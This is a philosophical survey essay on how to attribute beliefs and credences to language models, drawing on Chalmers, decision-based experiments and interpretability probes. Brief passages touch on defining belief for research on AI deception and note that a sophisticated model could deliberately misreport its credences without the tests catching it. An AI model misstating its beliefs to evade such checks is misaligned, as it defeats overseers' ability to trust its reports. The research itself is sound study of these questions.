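The hardware is a poor candidate for the system that is choosing, since different machines may process successive messages in the same conversation. Chalmers argues that what people talk to is best understood as a virtual entity tied to the memory of a particular conversation. *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors*, a forum post about his view, explains this with an online shopping cart. Many computers around the world may maintain the cart, but it is still one cart, and the customer can reliably add things to it. Similarly, a conversation continues as a single "thread" when each machine receives the earlier messages and carries on from them.

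This fits the coding agent well. Its instructions, tools, notes and the files it has read all belong to one job, and so do its options. Another job using the same network might have no access to config.yaml. Beliefs about this server therefore seem to belong to the instance. The boundaries of the instance also matter on a choice-relative account because, if the notes from one job are carried over to the next, an observer has to decide whether the first agent is still choosing or a new agent has read its notes.

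Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman also assign beliefs and desires to individual conversations. They think much of the talk about personas comes from a misguided search for a single set of beliefs for the whole model. If each conversation has its own agent, it isn't puzzling that two agents disagree.

Goldstein and Lederman differ from Chalmers on what to call these states. Chalmers says that a system has a "quasi-belief" if its behaviour can be appropriately interpreted as that of something with the belief. Interpretationists define belief itself this way, but Chalmers is only defining a new term, and he leaves open whether quasi-beliefs are real beliefs. Goldstein and Lederman see no need for the prefix. They think beliefs exist if they are part of the best theory of behaviour, just as tectonic plates exist if they are part of the best theory of geology. On their view, beliefs needn't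 correspond to structured representations inside the system.

In *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, Congdon (2025) worries that quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires are too easy to have. ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, turned users' statements into questions, so one could say it quasi-desired to know more about its users. The difference between ELIZA and a modern language model doesn't feel to Congdon like one of degree, and he thinks philosophers will eventually have to say whether models have beliefs or only quasi-beliefs. A defender of Chalmers could answer that a short list of rules predicts ELIZA's replies better than a desire to know more does, so an appropriate scheme of interpretation wouldn't attribute that desire to it. No comparably short list predicts what a coding agent will do.

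An observer can ask what a model quasi-believes without settling whether it has real beliefs. But Chalmers accepts that a model may lack quasi-beliefs in areas where its behaviour is too inconsistent, as long as it is consistent enough elsewhere. So the observer still has to check each quasi-belief separately.

The remaining candidate is the character, and a single conversation can contain several. Suppose a user asks the coding agent for a short play in which Ana is sure that the server reads config.yaml and Bo is sure that it reads settings.json. It would be wrong to attribute both beliefs to the agent. If the user then asks the agent to change the port, the agent can send only the commands its tools allow. Ana and Bo make choices within the play, but these affect the server only if the agent acts on them. This suggests assigning a belief to whatever has the options that the belief is supposed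 to guide.

The case of Gemini and Qwen is less clear, because a single character produced every reply in the conversation. If a character persists through a whole job, handles all the tools and guides every choice, the character and the instance may be equivalent for inferring beliefs. But if a short message can replace the character, an observer who wants to predict the rest of the conversation should give more weight to what stays the same when the character changes.

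Suppose a thousand conversations begin with the same question about config.yaml, and sampling produces the answer "No" in 400 of them. Before the answer appears, the instances differ only in the random numbers to come, so it would be odd to say that 400 of them already believe that the server ignores the file. Afterwards they also differ in their contexts, because each continues from its own answer. If an instance that wrote "No" then edits settings.json when asked to move the port, and its other choices fit that answer too, it may have acquired a belief from a random draw. If it edits config.yaml anyway, the "No" was poor evidence of what it believed. An observer can check whether the answer affects later choices by copying one conversation many times just before the answer and comparing what the copies go on to do.

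## Experiments that infer a model's beliefs from its decisions

Someone watching a coding agent has to guess its options, its aims and the facts its choices depend on. An experimenter can remove much of this guesswork by describing a case, picking one yes-or-no question about it, and offering a model choices that depend on the answer. The experimenter then needs a rule for inferring a belief from the model's choices.

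### Acting as though one had observed something

Research on deceptive AI needs a rule for inferring beliefs from behaviour, because one agent deceives another only if it gives the other a false belief. In 2023 Francis Rhys Ward and colleagues proposed a definition of belief based only on behaviour. Under this definition, as restated in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (Sahbane, Ward and Åslund, 2023), an agent believes a proposition if it acts as though it had observed that the proposition was true, and would have acted differently if it had observed that the proposition was false.

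Their example is a two-player game. The signaller is strong with probability 0.9 and weak otherwise, and chooses whether to defend or retreat. The target sees this choice but not the signaller's strength, then decides whether to attack. It scores a point for attacking a weak signaller or sparing a strong one. In equilibrium, the signaller always defends, and the target attacks only if it sees a retreat. So when a weak signaller defends, the target holds back, as it would if it had observed that the signaller was strong. If it had observed that the signaller was weak, it would have attacked. By the definition, the target falsely believes that the signaller is strong.

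The requirement that the agent would have acted differently excludes a system that does the same thing whatever the facts, such as a coding agent that edits config.yaml in every project. But the definition makes belief depend heavily on the stakes. The signaller always defends, so a defence carries no information, and the target should still have a credence of 0.9 that the signaller is strong. Suppose the target loses ten points if it holds back against a weak signaller. Holding back then has an expected utility of 0.9 − 1 = −0.1 and attacking has 0.1, so the target attacks. The definition implies that the target believes the signaller is weak, although its credence hasn't changed.

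The definition also gives odd results when there are more than two possibilities. Suppose the coding agent's credences in direct, copy and separate worlds are 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3. It edits config.yaml, as it would if it had observed that the world is direct. If it had observed that the world isn't direct, its credences in copy and separate worlds would be 0.4 and 0.6, and it would edit settings.json. By the definition, it therefore believes that the world is direct, even though its credence in that is only 0.5. An agent with credences of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 makes the same edit but has no such belief, because it would still edit config.yaml if it learned that the world isn't direct. Later experiments avoid both problems by looking for a degree of belief and using only questions with two answers.

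### Whether choices fit a stated probability

The probability a model states when asked might have nothing to do with how it acts. In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) ask whether a roughly rational agent could hold the stated probability and still make the model's choices. They describe a patient and ask the model how likely the patient is to have some condition. They ask for a diagnosis of the same patient in a separate conversation, so the model can't adjust its diagnosis to a number it has just written.

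Their agents don't have to maximise expected utility exactly. An agent of this kind chooses a probability λₐ for each action a so as to maximise

Σ λₐ · EU(a) − C(λ),

where EU(a) is the action's expected utility and C is a convex penalty, which can make the agent spread its choices over several actions or stay close to a habit. Yamin and colleagues assume nothing about how much the agent values a correct diagnosis. They only require that its utilities depend on the action and on whether the patient is ill, and not on the rest of the description. Without that restriction, any choices at all would fit an agent that just liked making them for those patients, much like one of Armstrong and Mindermann's absurd pairs. Yamin and colleagues accept that this is partly a decision about how to interpret the agent. No observation could distinguish preferences that vary with the signs of an illness from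 beliefs about the illness, so they count both as belief.

They prove that the choices and stated probabilities fit some agent of roughly this kind if and only if they meet two conditions:

- **Sufficiency.** Among patients to whom the model gives the same probability, its choices carry no further information about who is ill.
- **Monotonicity.** As the stated probability rises, the model's choices shift towards actions that are worth more if the patient is ill.

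For example, suppose a model states a 0.3 probability of an illness for each of 100 patients, and 30 of them have it. The model diagnoses the illness in 20 patients, of whom 12 have it, and 18 of the other 80 also have it. The rate of illness is 60 per cent among the diagnosed patients and 22.5 per cent among the rest, so the model's choices reflect something that its stated probability leaves out. Monotonicity is necessary because a model that stated random numbers and made random diagnoses would pass the test of sufficiency.

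Yamin and colleagues ran the tests on four diagnostic tasks. Two used records of real people to test diagnosis of heart disease and diabetes, and two used probability models that a pediatric specialist had built for fever and infant crying. Each task had 200 cases, and the researchers asked each question five times. A model could diagnose the condition, rule it out or decline to decide. Sufficiency failed in all 16 combinations of model and task. To measure the size of the failure, the researchers predicted each patient's real condition from the stated probability, then checked how much the error fell when they also used the model's choice. They also measured how much the stated probability changed when the prompt mentioned a scoring rule that rewards honest estimates.

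| Model | Fall in error from adding the choice | Variation when the prompt is repeated | Change when the prompt mentions scoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 6% | 11 points | 11 points |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 5% | 9 points | 7 points |
| DeepSeek R1 | 5% | 9 points | 9 points |
| Llama 4 Scout | 15% | 10 points | 22 points |

The margin of error on the table's first figure includes zero for GPT-5 and DeepSeek R1, so their stated probabilities left out only a little of what guided their choices. Llama 4 Scout's stated probabilities left out more and changed a good deal with the wording. Monotonicity held up better. In nine of the 16 combinations, the choices clearly moved in the right direction as the stated probability rose, and only Llama 4 Scout on the fever task clearly violated monotonicity.

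The researchers also checked whether the stated probabilities were consistent with each other. A model's probability that a patient is ill should equal the average of its probabilities of illness given each possible value of some further fact, weighted by how likely each value is. The models usually departed from this rule by much more than a statistical model trained on the real data did, and those whose choices best fitted their stated probabilities weren't reliably closer to it. A system can apparently act quite consistently on probabilities that are inconsistent with each other.

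A model could pass both tests and still misstate its credences. Suppose it squared every credence before stating it, reporting 0.9 as 0.81 and 0.5 as 0.25. Squaring keeps the probabilities in the same order and never merges two of them, so this model would pass whenever an honest one did. This is possible because the tests assume so little about utilities that a suitable change in how much the agent values each outcome can make up for the distorted credence. Yamin and colleagues describe a pass as closer to failing to refute the stated belief than to proving it, and note that a sophisticated agent could misreport on purpose without being caught.

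### One number behind sixteen answers

Smolin and Wilder don't assume that the stated probability is the belief. They treat it as one of many imperfect signs of a hidden degree of belief, and ask whether a single number for each case can account for all of them. They gave nine language models 500 cases in each of three domains:

- **Kidney disease.** The model reads a patient's age, weight, medical history and similar facts from a national health survey in the United States. The question is whether the patient has chronic kidney disease.
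- **Werewolf.** In this party game, the players try to work out which of them are secretly werewolves. The model reads everything that one innocent player has seen so far in a game between other language models. The question is whether a certain other player is a werewolf.
- **Social science.** The model reads the materials that two groups of people saw in a survey experiment. The question is whether the average response was higher in the first group.

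The researchers gave each model 16 prompts per case. Three asked how likely the answer "yes" was, as a number, a range or a phrase such as "somewhat likely". One asked for a plain decision, such as whether to screen the patient. The other twelve asked for decisions at probability thresholds of 5, 10, 20 and 33.3 per cent, each expressed in three equivalent ways. For the 20 per cent threshold, the researchers could tell the model to screen the patient if the probability of disease was at least 20 per cent, tell it that missing the disease was four times as bad as screening a healthy patient, or offer it a bet that gained four points if the patient had the disease and lost one if not. If the probability of disease is p, the bet is worth taking when 4p > 1 − p, which means p > 0.2.

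Let z be the hidden number for a case, between 0 and 1. For each two-way decision j, Smolin and Wilder assume that the chance P of choosing "yes" satisfies

log(P / (1 − P)) = αⱼ + βⱼ · log(z / (1 − z)),

with βⱼ above zero. The constants αⱼ and βⱼ are the same for every case, and only z varies from patient to patient or game to game. Together the constants fix a threshold, the value of z at which the model is equally likely to choose either option, and βⱼ fixes how sharply its behaviour changes there. With a threshold of 0.2 and a βⱼ of 2, for instance, the model chooses "yes" 16 per cent of the time when z is 0.1 and 94 per cent of the time when z is 0.5.

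The researchers estimated the constants from some of the cases and made predictions for others. For each new case, they worked out z from the three likelihood answers alone and used it to predict the 13 decisions. They also worked out z from the decisions and used it to predict the likelihood answers. Concordance is the share of pairs of cases that the predictions put in the right order, and guessing would give 0.5. For highly capable models, it was between about 0.8 and 0.95, and the predictions accounted for between 60 and 90 per cent of the variation in answers (R²).

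Weaker models scored much lower. Their chance of choosing "yes" still rose with z, but slowly and noisily, whereas the strongest models came close to switching from "no" to "yes" at a definite point. The comparison probably makes some of the weaker models look better than they are, because the researchers dropped any case in which they couldn't read all 16 of a model's answers. That removed 37 per cent of the Werewolf cases for Llama 3.1 70B and none for GPT-5.6 Terra, one of the newest models in the study.

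The formula's simplicity matters because a flexible enough formula can fit almost anything. Smolin and Wilder also tried giving each case two hidden numbers and allowing a more flexible relationship between z and the choices, but neither change noticeably improved the predictions. For capable models, the stated probability alone provided over 90 per cent of the predictive performance of the full set of prompts.

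The model only chooses what to write, and its answers don't cause any patient to be screened or any player to leave the game. Every prompt also requires the model to give its reasoning first, so a capable model might work out a probability each time and apply the prompt's rule to it. That would explain the results even if the model carried no number from one answer to the next. This is compatible with a dispositional account, on which a belief is largely a stable disposition to reach the same estimate and act on it. But the experiment doesn't show that the model would act on the same estimate if its choices had effects outside the conversation.

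### New framings and new subjects

If z is a degree of belief, an observer who knows it should be able to predict choices of a kind they have never seen the model make. Smolin and Wilder tested this by fitting the link on two of the three ways of stating the payoffs and predicting decisions under the third. For example, they might predict bets without having seen any. They also fitted the link on two of the domains and predicted decisions in the remaining one, then combined the two tests. For the most capable models, the predictions put nearly all pairs of cases in the right order and had an R² of roughly 0.6 to 0.8. Predictions for weaker models were significantly worse.

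The link from belief to choice carried over here, but no particular belief did, so the researchers still had to work out z for each new case from some of the model's other answers. The result is impressive even so, because a rule about how confidence in a medical diagnosis affects screening need not apply to voting in a party game unless confidence plays the same part in both.

The same data help set the scale of z. The formula alone doesn't make z a probability. If we multiplied the odds of z by four in every case and adjusted each αⱼ to match, the predicted decisions would be the same. The same trade between credence and utility made the confident and undecided agents indistinguishable in the port case, where their credences of 0.8 and 0.5 had odds of four and one. Smolin and Wilder set the scale by assuming that the probability a model states equals z on average.

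The researchers can use the stated payoffs to check this assumption. A model that takes the payoffs at face value should switch to "yes" at a z of 0.2 when the bet pays four to one, and at the same z under the two equivalent wordings. Of the three models that the researchers examined closely, GPT-5.6 Terra came nearest to the correct thresholds, followed by Qwen3 32B and then Gemma 3 4B. A model that squared its credences before stating them would fail this check, because it would accept the bet as soon as its stated probability passed 0.04. The researchers can therefore detect a distortion that the medical tests couldn't reveal, but only by assuming that the model adopts the payoffs in the prompt as its own.

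Weaker models also showed framing effects. They often needed a higher z to accept a bet than to make the equivalent decision under a stated threshold. Smolin and Wilder don't call this irrational, since someone who dislikes risk may reasonably treat a bet differently. They argue that such a model can still have degrees of belief, because its choices under each wording vary with one number, even if it doesn't convert that number into choices the way the prompt asks. On this view, a model that gives an event a 60 per cent probability and then refuses a good bet on it may have a stable belief but a poor grasp of bets. An observer with only those two answers couldn't tell it from a model with no belief.

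### How much of the belief belongs to the instance

Each of the 16 prompts started a new instance, so a single z described answers from 16 conversations. Much of what z measures must therefore come from the trained network and the description of the case, which all the conversations shared. But an instance that reasons before it answers may also reach its own view, because chance affects which tokens it writes.

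Smolin and Wilder measured this by giving Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 30 cases from each domain and asking them to reason about how likely the answer was, without asking for a number. For each case they sampled five pieces of reasoning, then continued each piece five times with a request for a probability. About half of the variation in the answers to a case came from which piece of reasoning the model had written. If the reasoning made no difference, answers that continued the same piece would be no more alike than answers that continued different pieces.

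The researchers then sampled 20 pieces of reasoning per case and put all 16 prompts after each one. The three likelihood answers usually predicted the decisions better, sometimes much better, when the answers and decisions followed the same reasoning. But answers that followed one piece of reasoning still gave some information about decisions that followed another. So the belief can't be attributed entirely to the network or entirely to the instance. An observer predicting how a conversation will continue should look at that conversation, but can rely on what other instances believe if it has barely begun.

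The test is limited because neither model was among the strongest in the study, and stronger models might reach the same view however their reasoning starts. The written reasoning might also affect later answers only superficially. If it ends by calling the player "very suspicious", the instance may then give a high probability because that matches the wording, not because its view has changed. One could check this by editing the final verdict, leaving the reasons unchanged, and seeing whether later decisions follow the verdict or the reasons.

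### The same prediction with different futures

Two people can give the same probability and hold it with very different firmness. Suppose one has seen a coin land heads once in two tosses, and another has seen it land heads 20 times in 40. If both began by treating every possible bias as equally likely, each should now give heads a probability of

(k + 1) / (n + 2) = 0.5,

where k is the number of heads in n tosses. Now they both see 16 more tosses, four of which are heads. The first person's probability should fall to 6/20 = 0.30 and the second's only to 25/58, or about 0.43.

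Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Future*, call the prediction the "content" of the belief and the belief's firmness its "weight". They measure weight as the number of new tosses the old belief is worth. They vary the proportion of heads in the old evidence and in m new tosses, and estimate how strongly the final prediction depends on each. If the prediction changes by a for each unit of the old proportion and by S for each unit of the new one, the weight is m · a / S. For an ideal reasoner whose old evidence is 64 tosses, the weight is exactly 64.

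The main test compares two prompts that contain the same evidence. One is a record that lists 64 coin tosses in order, and the other is a summary that gives only the number of heads and tails. An ideal reasoner would treat them as equivalent. The researchers picked records and summaries that led a model to almost the same probability of heads on the next toss, then added the same 16 new tosses to both. They tested six models with 8 to 32 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network. In four of them, the prediction moved 1.6 to 2.2 times as far after a summary as after a record. In Qwen3.8-27B, it moved 2.5 times as far after a record as after a summary. Qwen3-32B responded equally to both.

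Larger models were no closer to the ideal. Nine models of up to 397 billion parameters gave 64 tosses the weight of 20 to 53 new ones when the tosses were presented as a record, and 9 to 151 when they were presented as a summary. The wording of the question also mattered, although asking for the expected number of heads in the next hundred tosses should give the same result as asking for the probability of heads on the next one. When the prompt told Llama-3.1-8B the coin's rate of heads, the model didn't revise that rate at all when asked about a hundred tosses, but gave it the weight of 54 observations when asked about one.

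In some of the smaller models, even the current prediction depended on how the researchers obtained it. They either asked Llama-3.1-8B for the expected number of heads, or let it continue the list of tosses and looked at the probability it gave to heads. The table shows how closely each result followed the evidence in the prompt, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (completely).

| Evidence in the prompt | Continuing the list | Answering the question |
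|---|---|---|
| A record of 64 tosses | 0.74 | 0.02 |
| A statement of the coin's rate | 0.01 | 0.99 |

This closely resembles one of Elga and Rayo's access tables. The model can use information from a record to continue the list but not to answer a question, and the reverse is true of a stated rate. Li and colleagues point out that Smolin and Wilder found a single degree of belief behind all of a strong model's answers, whereas these smaller models have at best one for each way of reading off the prediction.

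The researchers think the models reconstruct the weight of their evidence each time by rereading the text, rather than keeping a tally. Consistent with this, when they blocked later parts of Llama-3.1-8B's computation from accessing the first 48 of 64 tosses, both the record's effect on the prediction and its weight fell to about a third. They also changed some models' internal activity directly, shifting the prediction as a different record would have. In the two models with 8 billion parameters, 16 new tosses removed most of this change, while a passage about a town library left it in place. The text contained no evidence for the change, so the model had nothing to reread.

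Reasoning before answering mostly removed the problem in Qwen3.8-27B, Qwen3-32B and Qwen3.5-122B. The models wrote down the old counts, added the new ones and answered from the total, which gave both a record and a summary of 64 tosses a weight between 58 and 67. Among three recent commercial models, Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Opus 5.5 gave both forms a weight near 64, though the researchers couldn't switch off Claude Opus 5.5's reasoning. GPT-6 Sol gave a summary only 0.55 to 0.73 times the weight of a record.

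These findings are compatible with Smolin and Wilder's, because the earlier study always prompted the model to reason and never added new evidence after a decision. But they limit what an observer can infer from z. Two cases can have the same z even if the model would abandon its prediction in one after a few contrary facts and keep it in the other. If a coding agent reads in its notes that config.yaml sets the port, the form of the notes might affect how readily the agent changes its mind when a restart fails.

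On a choice-relative account, firmness can be part of a belief's content if the options are rich enough. A bet on the next toss distinguishes only heads from tails, and both people who watched the coin give each outcome a probability of 0.5. Suppose they can also bet on whether the next two tosses will match. The person who has seen two tosses still considers it a serious possibility that the coin is heavily biased one way or the other, which would make a match more likely. By the same assumptions as before, this person should give a match a probability of 0.6, while the person who has seen 40 tosses should give it about 0.51. A bet that wins $1 on a match and loses $1.20 otherwise is therefore good for the first person and bad for the second. An experimenter could offer a model such bets and test whether its choices predict how far its estimate moves when new tosses arrive. If its choices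 didn't predict this, the model's beliefs about sequences of tosses would be separate from its dispositions to learn from them.

### Contents that coincide on every case

These experiments support attributing to capable models a degree of belief over two alternatives. But in each experiment the experimenter chose the alternatives, and usually the payoffs too, so the results are weaker evidence of what the belief is about.

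Nothing in Smolin and Wilder's formula stands for kidney disease or werewolves. The researchers estimate z from the answers alone, and call it a credence that the patient has kidney disease because the prompts mention kidney disease. That is a sensible reading of the prompts, but a good fit doesn't confirm it, because a number that measured something else would fit just as well if it varied with the answers in the same way.

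The method can't distinguish between two propositions that are true in exactly the same games. Under the Werewolf rules that the researchers print as an example, all the werewolves vote each night on whom to eliminate, so "Jamie is a werewolf" and "Jamie had a vote last night" are either both true or both false. A bet on one therefore pays exactly when a bet on the other does. If we reinterpret z as the model's credence that Jamie had a vote, every prediction stays the same, and so do the concordance and the R². Adding thousands more games under the same rules wouldn't help. To separate the two contents, an experimenter would need games in which one proposition is true and the other false, for example because one werewolf has to miss the first night's vote. The model could then choose between a bet on the role and a bet on the vote.

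The port case shows why the choice of options matters as well as the choice of cases. If the same kind of experiment used 500 software projects without start-up scripts, "the server reads config.yaml" and "editing config.yaml will move the port" would be true in the same projects, so z could be a credence in either. In projects with a script that copies the port from config.yaml to settings.json, the first proposition is false and the second is true. But the choice between the two edits still doesn't depend on the first, so the experimenter also has to offer a choice that does, such as whether to delete settings.json. An agent that had read the script carefully should confidently edit config.yaml and confidently refuse to delete settings.json. No single number of the kind in Smolin and Wilder's formula would explain both of these choices as well as the agent's choices in direct and separate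 projects.

Nearly all the prompts about a case raised the same two-way question, in Hoek's sense, so a rational agent would have needed only one number. Even if a model had detailed views about the patient's kidneys, or about which players were working together, a second hidden number would not have improved the predictions. The finding that it didn't improve them therefore doesn't show that the models' beliefs about these cases were simple.

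Sometimes the data can't distinguish between two beliefs with different contents. In Yamin and colleagues' diabetes task, the prompts ask whether the patient has diabetes or pre-diabetes, but the recorded answer is whether that person reported in a survey that a doctor had diagnosed it. People with undiagnosed diabetes have the disease but no diagnosis to report, and the records don't identify them. If a model gave its probability for the disease but based its decision on the likely diagnosis, its decisions could carry information about the recorded answer that its stated probability lacked. Under the test of sufficiency, the stated belief would appear incomplete, even though the model had separate beliefs about the disease and the diagnosis.

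A rival interpretation that matters more for language models is that z measures how likely an expert would be to say "yes" after reading the same description. For most patients, an expert's verdict and the model's best estimate of the truth will agree. An experimenter could separate them by adding to the prompt that doctors who see profiles like this one usually miss the disease. A credence in the disease should then rise, or at least stay the same, while an estimate of what doctors would say should fall. Offering the model bets on each proposition would show which one guides its decision to screen. The method allows such a test, but an experimenter has to think of the rival interpretation before designing it.

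No new case can separate two contents that are true in exactly the same possible worlds. Stalnaker counts them as one content, so for him there is nothing left to identify, but the method could still cause him trouble. Smolin and Wilder's prompts, which offer bets at various odds and ask for a probability, would work just as well for the question whether 391 is prime. A model that couldn't immediately factor 391 might answer all of them as though its credence were 0.7. A single number would predict its choices as well as it does for kidney disease, although 391 is not prime in any possible world. Stalnaker would have to say that the model is unsure what the sentence "391 is prime" expresses, and its bets wouldn't show whether he was right.

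## Whether a model's internal states can settle what its choices leave open

The confident agent and the undecided agent in the port case have different credences about which file the server reads. Their utilities offset this difference, so they choose alike unless they can change which file the server reads. On the representational view they still differ in belief, because a system's beliefs depend on what it represents internally and how it uses those representations. Researchers can record every number a language model computes, so they can look for this difference directly.

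Suppose each agent computes a credence and a utility and multiplies them. An observer could find out which number is the credence by showing the agents new evidence about the server, because the credence should change while the utility stays the same. But a network might store only the products, which are equal in the two agents. Then nothing inside the agents would determine which description is right, and an observer who examined them would learn no more than the choices had shown.

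### Four conditions on an internal belief

Herrmann and Levinstein ask whether a language model internally marks claims as true or false and uses those marks to work out what to write. Researchers usually look for such marks with a probe, a second, much smaller model. When a network processes a sentence, it produces long lists of numbers called activations. Researchers record the activations for many true and false sentences, then train the probe to classify each sentence as true or false using only its activations. This is a bit like using a brain scan to work out whether someone believes the claim they are thinking about.

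Herrmann and Levinstein propose four conditions for counting a state as belief-like, each a matter of degree. The first is accuracy. Decoded beliefs should mostly be true on subjects where the model ought to know the truth, since true beliefs are supposed to help explain the model's good performance. Researchers can test this with settled facts, but these are also mostly widely believed and easy to check online, so a probe might detect one of those properties instead. In one set of experiments, probes reached over 80 per cent accuracy on sentences about common facts, none of which contained a negation. When Herrmann and Levinstein added sentences like "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy fell to between 40 and 60 per cent, about the same as guessing.

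The second condition is coherence. The model shouldn't mark both a sentence and its negation as true, and rewording a sentence without changing its meaning shouldn't change the mark. A probe that works on two sentences should also work when "and" joins them. Researchers can test coherence without knowing the facts. For example, nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even or odd, but a coherent model won't mark both answers as true. But many states other than belief are also coherent, such as one that tracks what is true in some other possible world.

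Uniformity, the third condition, requires the same decoding method to work for different subjects, such as the locations of cities and the sizes of numbers. Researchers can test it by training a probe on one subject and using it on another. The evidence is mixed. Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, describe research that found two patterns of activation for truth, one that carries over to new topics and one that depends on whether the sentence is negated. Herrmann and Levinstein accept that uniformity doesn't fit some popular accounts of belief, but they include it because researchers can't make much use of a representation if they have to search for it again in every new subject. Uniformity is therefore a better test of a measuring method than of whether something has beliefs, since a person with fragmented beliefs might store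 information differently for different purposes and still have beliefs.

The last condition is that the model uses the state when it produces text, as one draws on a belief. Suppose someone asks a model whether to take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple out in the rain, and it recommends the umbrella. Researchers could then alter the activations so that the model represents "umbrellas help keep people dry" as false. If it now recommends the newspaper, it was probably relying on the representation. But the result researchers should expect depends on the model's aims. A model that wanted the person to get wet would recommend the apple, and it too would be relying on a true belief about umbrellas. So testing for use requires evidence from behaviour and an assumption about what the model wants, and inferring beliefs from choices requires both as well.

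### Why decoding a fact is not enough

Goldstein and Levinstein explain the need for this last condition with Othello-GPT, a small language model that researchers trained on lists of moves in the board game Othello. The training data didn't include the rules or a picture of the board, but probes could predict from the model's activations whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or empty, with an error rate of 1.7 per cent. The model might keep track of the board. Alternatively, the activations might contain only a record of the moves, and the probe might have learned the rules during its own training and computed the board from that record. Or the model might represent the board in one way while the probe relies on some other trace that the model never uses.

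A probe could mislead an observer about the coding agent in the same way. Suppose researchers trained one on 500 software projects to predict whether the server reads config.yaml. If the agent has read a start-up script, its activations will probably contain traces of that script. The probe could learn that servers in projects with such a script usually read settings.json. It would then give the right answer for many projects even if the agent had never worked out which file the server reads.

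To rule this out, researchers change the activations. In Othello-GPT, they altered them so that a probe would read a black square as white, and the model's moves changed to suit the altered board. This is behavioural evidence that nobody can get by watching the model play, because the prompt stays the same and only the suspected representation changes. Friedman and Duede point out, though, that probes give very different results if researchers label the pieces "mine" and "yours" instead of "black" and "white". Anyone who knows whose turn it is can translate between the two descriptions, so both pick out the same possibilities. The probes may therefore reveal something about how the model stores the board, which Stalnaker would leave out of the content of its belief.

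### A log of a system's thoughts

Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, proposes a more ambitious programme, which is to explain a system in terms of its attitudes to propositions, such as believing or wanting something to be true. He argues that finding out which concepts are active isn't enough. If the concepts of killing and of humans are both active, the system might be representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". Researchers also need to know the system's attitude to the proposition, since believing that a war has started is very different from aiming to start one. The long-term goal is a "thought log" that lists a system's goals, judgements and credences as they change. For a chess program, it might include the goal of winning, a credence of 0.8 that a certain queen move will win, and the goal of making that move.

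Existing methods can't produce such a log. To train a probe, someone has to choose a proposition in advance and know when it is true, so the probe can't reveal a belief that nobody thought to look for. It also isn't obvious how to extend probes to goals. Another method finds and edits the part of a network that seems to store a fact. Researchers used it to make a model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, and the model then advised people to fly to Rome to see it. But when prompted to complete a sentence about a tower in Rome, it didn't name the Eiffel Tower. In Elga and Rayo's terms, the edit put the information in some rows of the model's access table but not others. A model's written reasoning already consists of sentences, but it often misstates what led to the answer.

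Chalmers describes two kinds of principle for working out what an internal state represents. On information principles, this depends on what the state correlates with under the relevant conditions, as when certain brain cells fire in response to edges. On use principles, it depends on what the state causes. Many theories now combine the two, because information works badly for abstract concepts such as democracy, and use often leaves several interpretations open. Stalnaker's account also combines them, so he and Chalmers disagree less than the contrast between behaviour and internal states suggests. Chalmers also thinks that doing what you believe will bring about what you want is plausibly part of having beliefs and desires. A thought log that didn't help predict a system's actions would therefore be poor by his own standard.

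Friedman and Duede reply that looking inside a model can't identify its beliefs without a good deal of behavioural evidence. They draw on the philosopher Michael Bratman's distinction between believing a claim and merely accepting it, which means treating it as good enough to act on. Suppose a user tells the coding agent to assume, for this job, that the server reads config.yaml. The agent might plan, edit and answer questions on that assumption, and the internal state responsible could be coherent and widely used. Current probes probably couldn't distinguish that state from a belief. But a belief should respond to evidence and stay the same in different contexts, while what an agent accepts can vary with the practical stakes. An observer could raise the stakes, or give the agent a different job on the same server, and see whether it still relies on the claim.

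They compare this with research on weakly electric fish, which sense their surroundings through electric fields. Biologists had been applying signals that covered the whole fish. When they watched fish catch prey, they realised that broad signals like these were mainly used for communication and that prey produced narrow ones. Experiments with narrow signals then led them to a filtering mechanism they would otherwise have missed. Likewise, researchers may need to know what a model does in many situations before they know what to look for inside it.

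This is a good argument for starting with behaviour, but researchers could still learn plenty from internal evidence. Once they had identified clear cases of belief and acceptance from behaviour, they could try to train a probe to tell the two apart. If the probe worked, it might predict which assumptions an agent would drop when the stakes rose.

### Decoded beliefs and an agent's moves

*The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared an agent's internal states with its choices in a setting where the right answers were known. The researchers had gpt-oss-20b, a fairly small OpenAI model, navigate a nine-by-nine grid drawn in text. The agent had to collect a key, go through a locked door and reach a goal. At each step it saw the whole grid, including its own position, and whether it had the key, but not its previous moves. It reasoned in writing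 and then moved left, right, up or down. The researchers analysed 3,194 moves.

They trained probes to decode the agent's position, whether it had the key and whether the door was open. To estimate what the agent wanted, they looked for a set of values for the possible situations that would make its actual moves likely. They could then calculate, for each move, how far it fell short of the best move given the decoded beliefs and estimated values:

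R = expected value of the best move − expected value of the actual move.

The researchers call R the "belief-action gap". In an example they constructed, moving right has an expected value of 2.47 and moving up has 3.95, so an agent that moves right has a gap of 1.48. The table compares results from when the agent had to choose a move immediately, before any reasoning, with results from after it had finished reasoning. The figures for position come from situations that were not used to train the probes, and the gap is an average over all moves.

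| | Before reasoning | After reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Probe finds the agent's exact square | 34.8% | 13.1% |
| Probe is at most one square off | 95.5% | 60.8% |
| Average belief-action gap | 0.467 | 0.268 |

After reasoning, the agent's moves fitted the decoded beliefs better, even though those beliefs had become less precise. The gap measures how much value the moves lost, not how often they went against the decoded beliefs. Not all of it should be treated as a failure to act on those beliefs, because the formula behind the estimated values assumes that the agent sometimes makes worse moves. Suppose the agent knows exactly where it is, and one move leads to a situation worth 1 while the other three lead to situations worth 0. An agent that followed the formula perfectly would make the best move only 48 per cent of the time and have an average gap of 0.52. The estimated values are also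 rough. In new situations, they predicted 29 per cent of the agent's moves before reasoning and 45 per cent after, compared with 25 per cent for random guessing.

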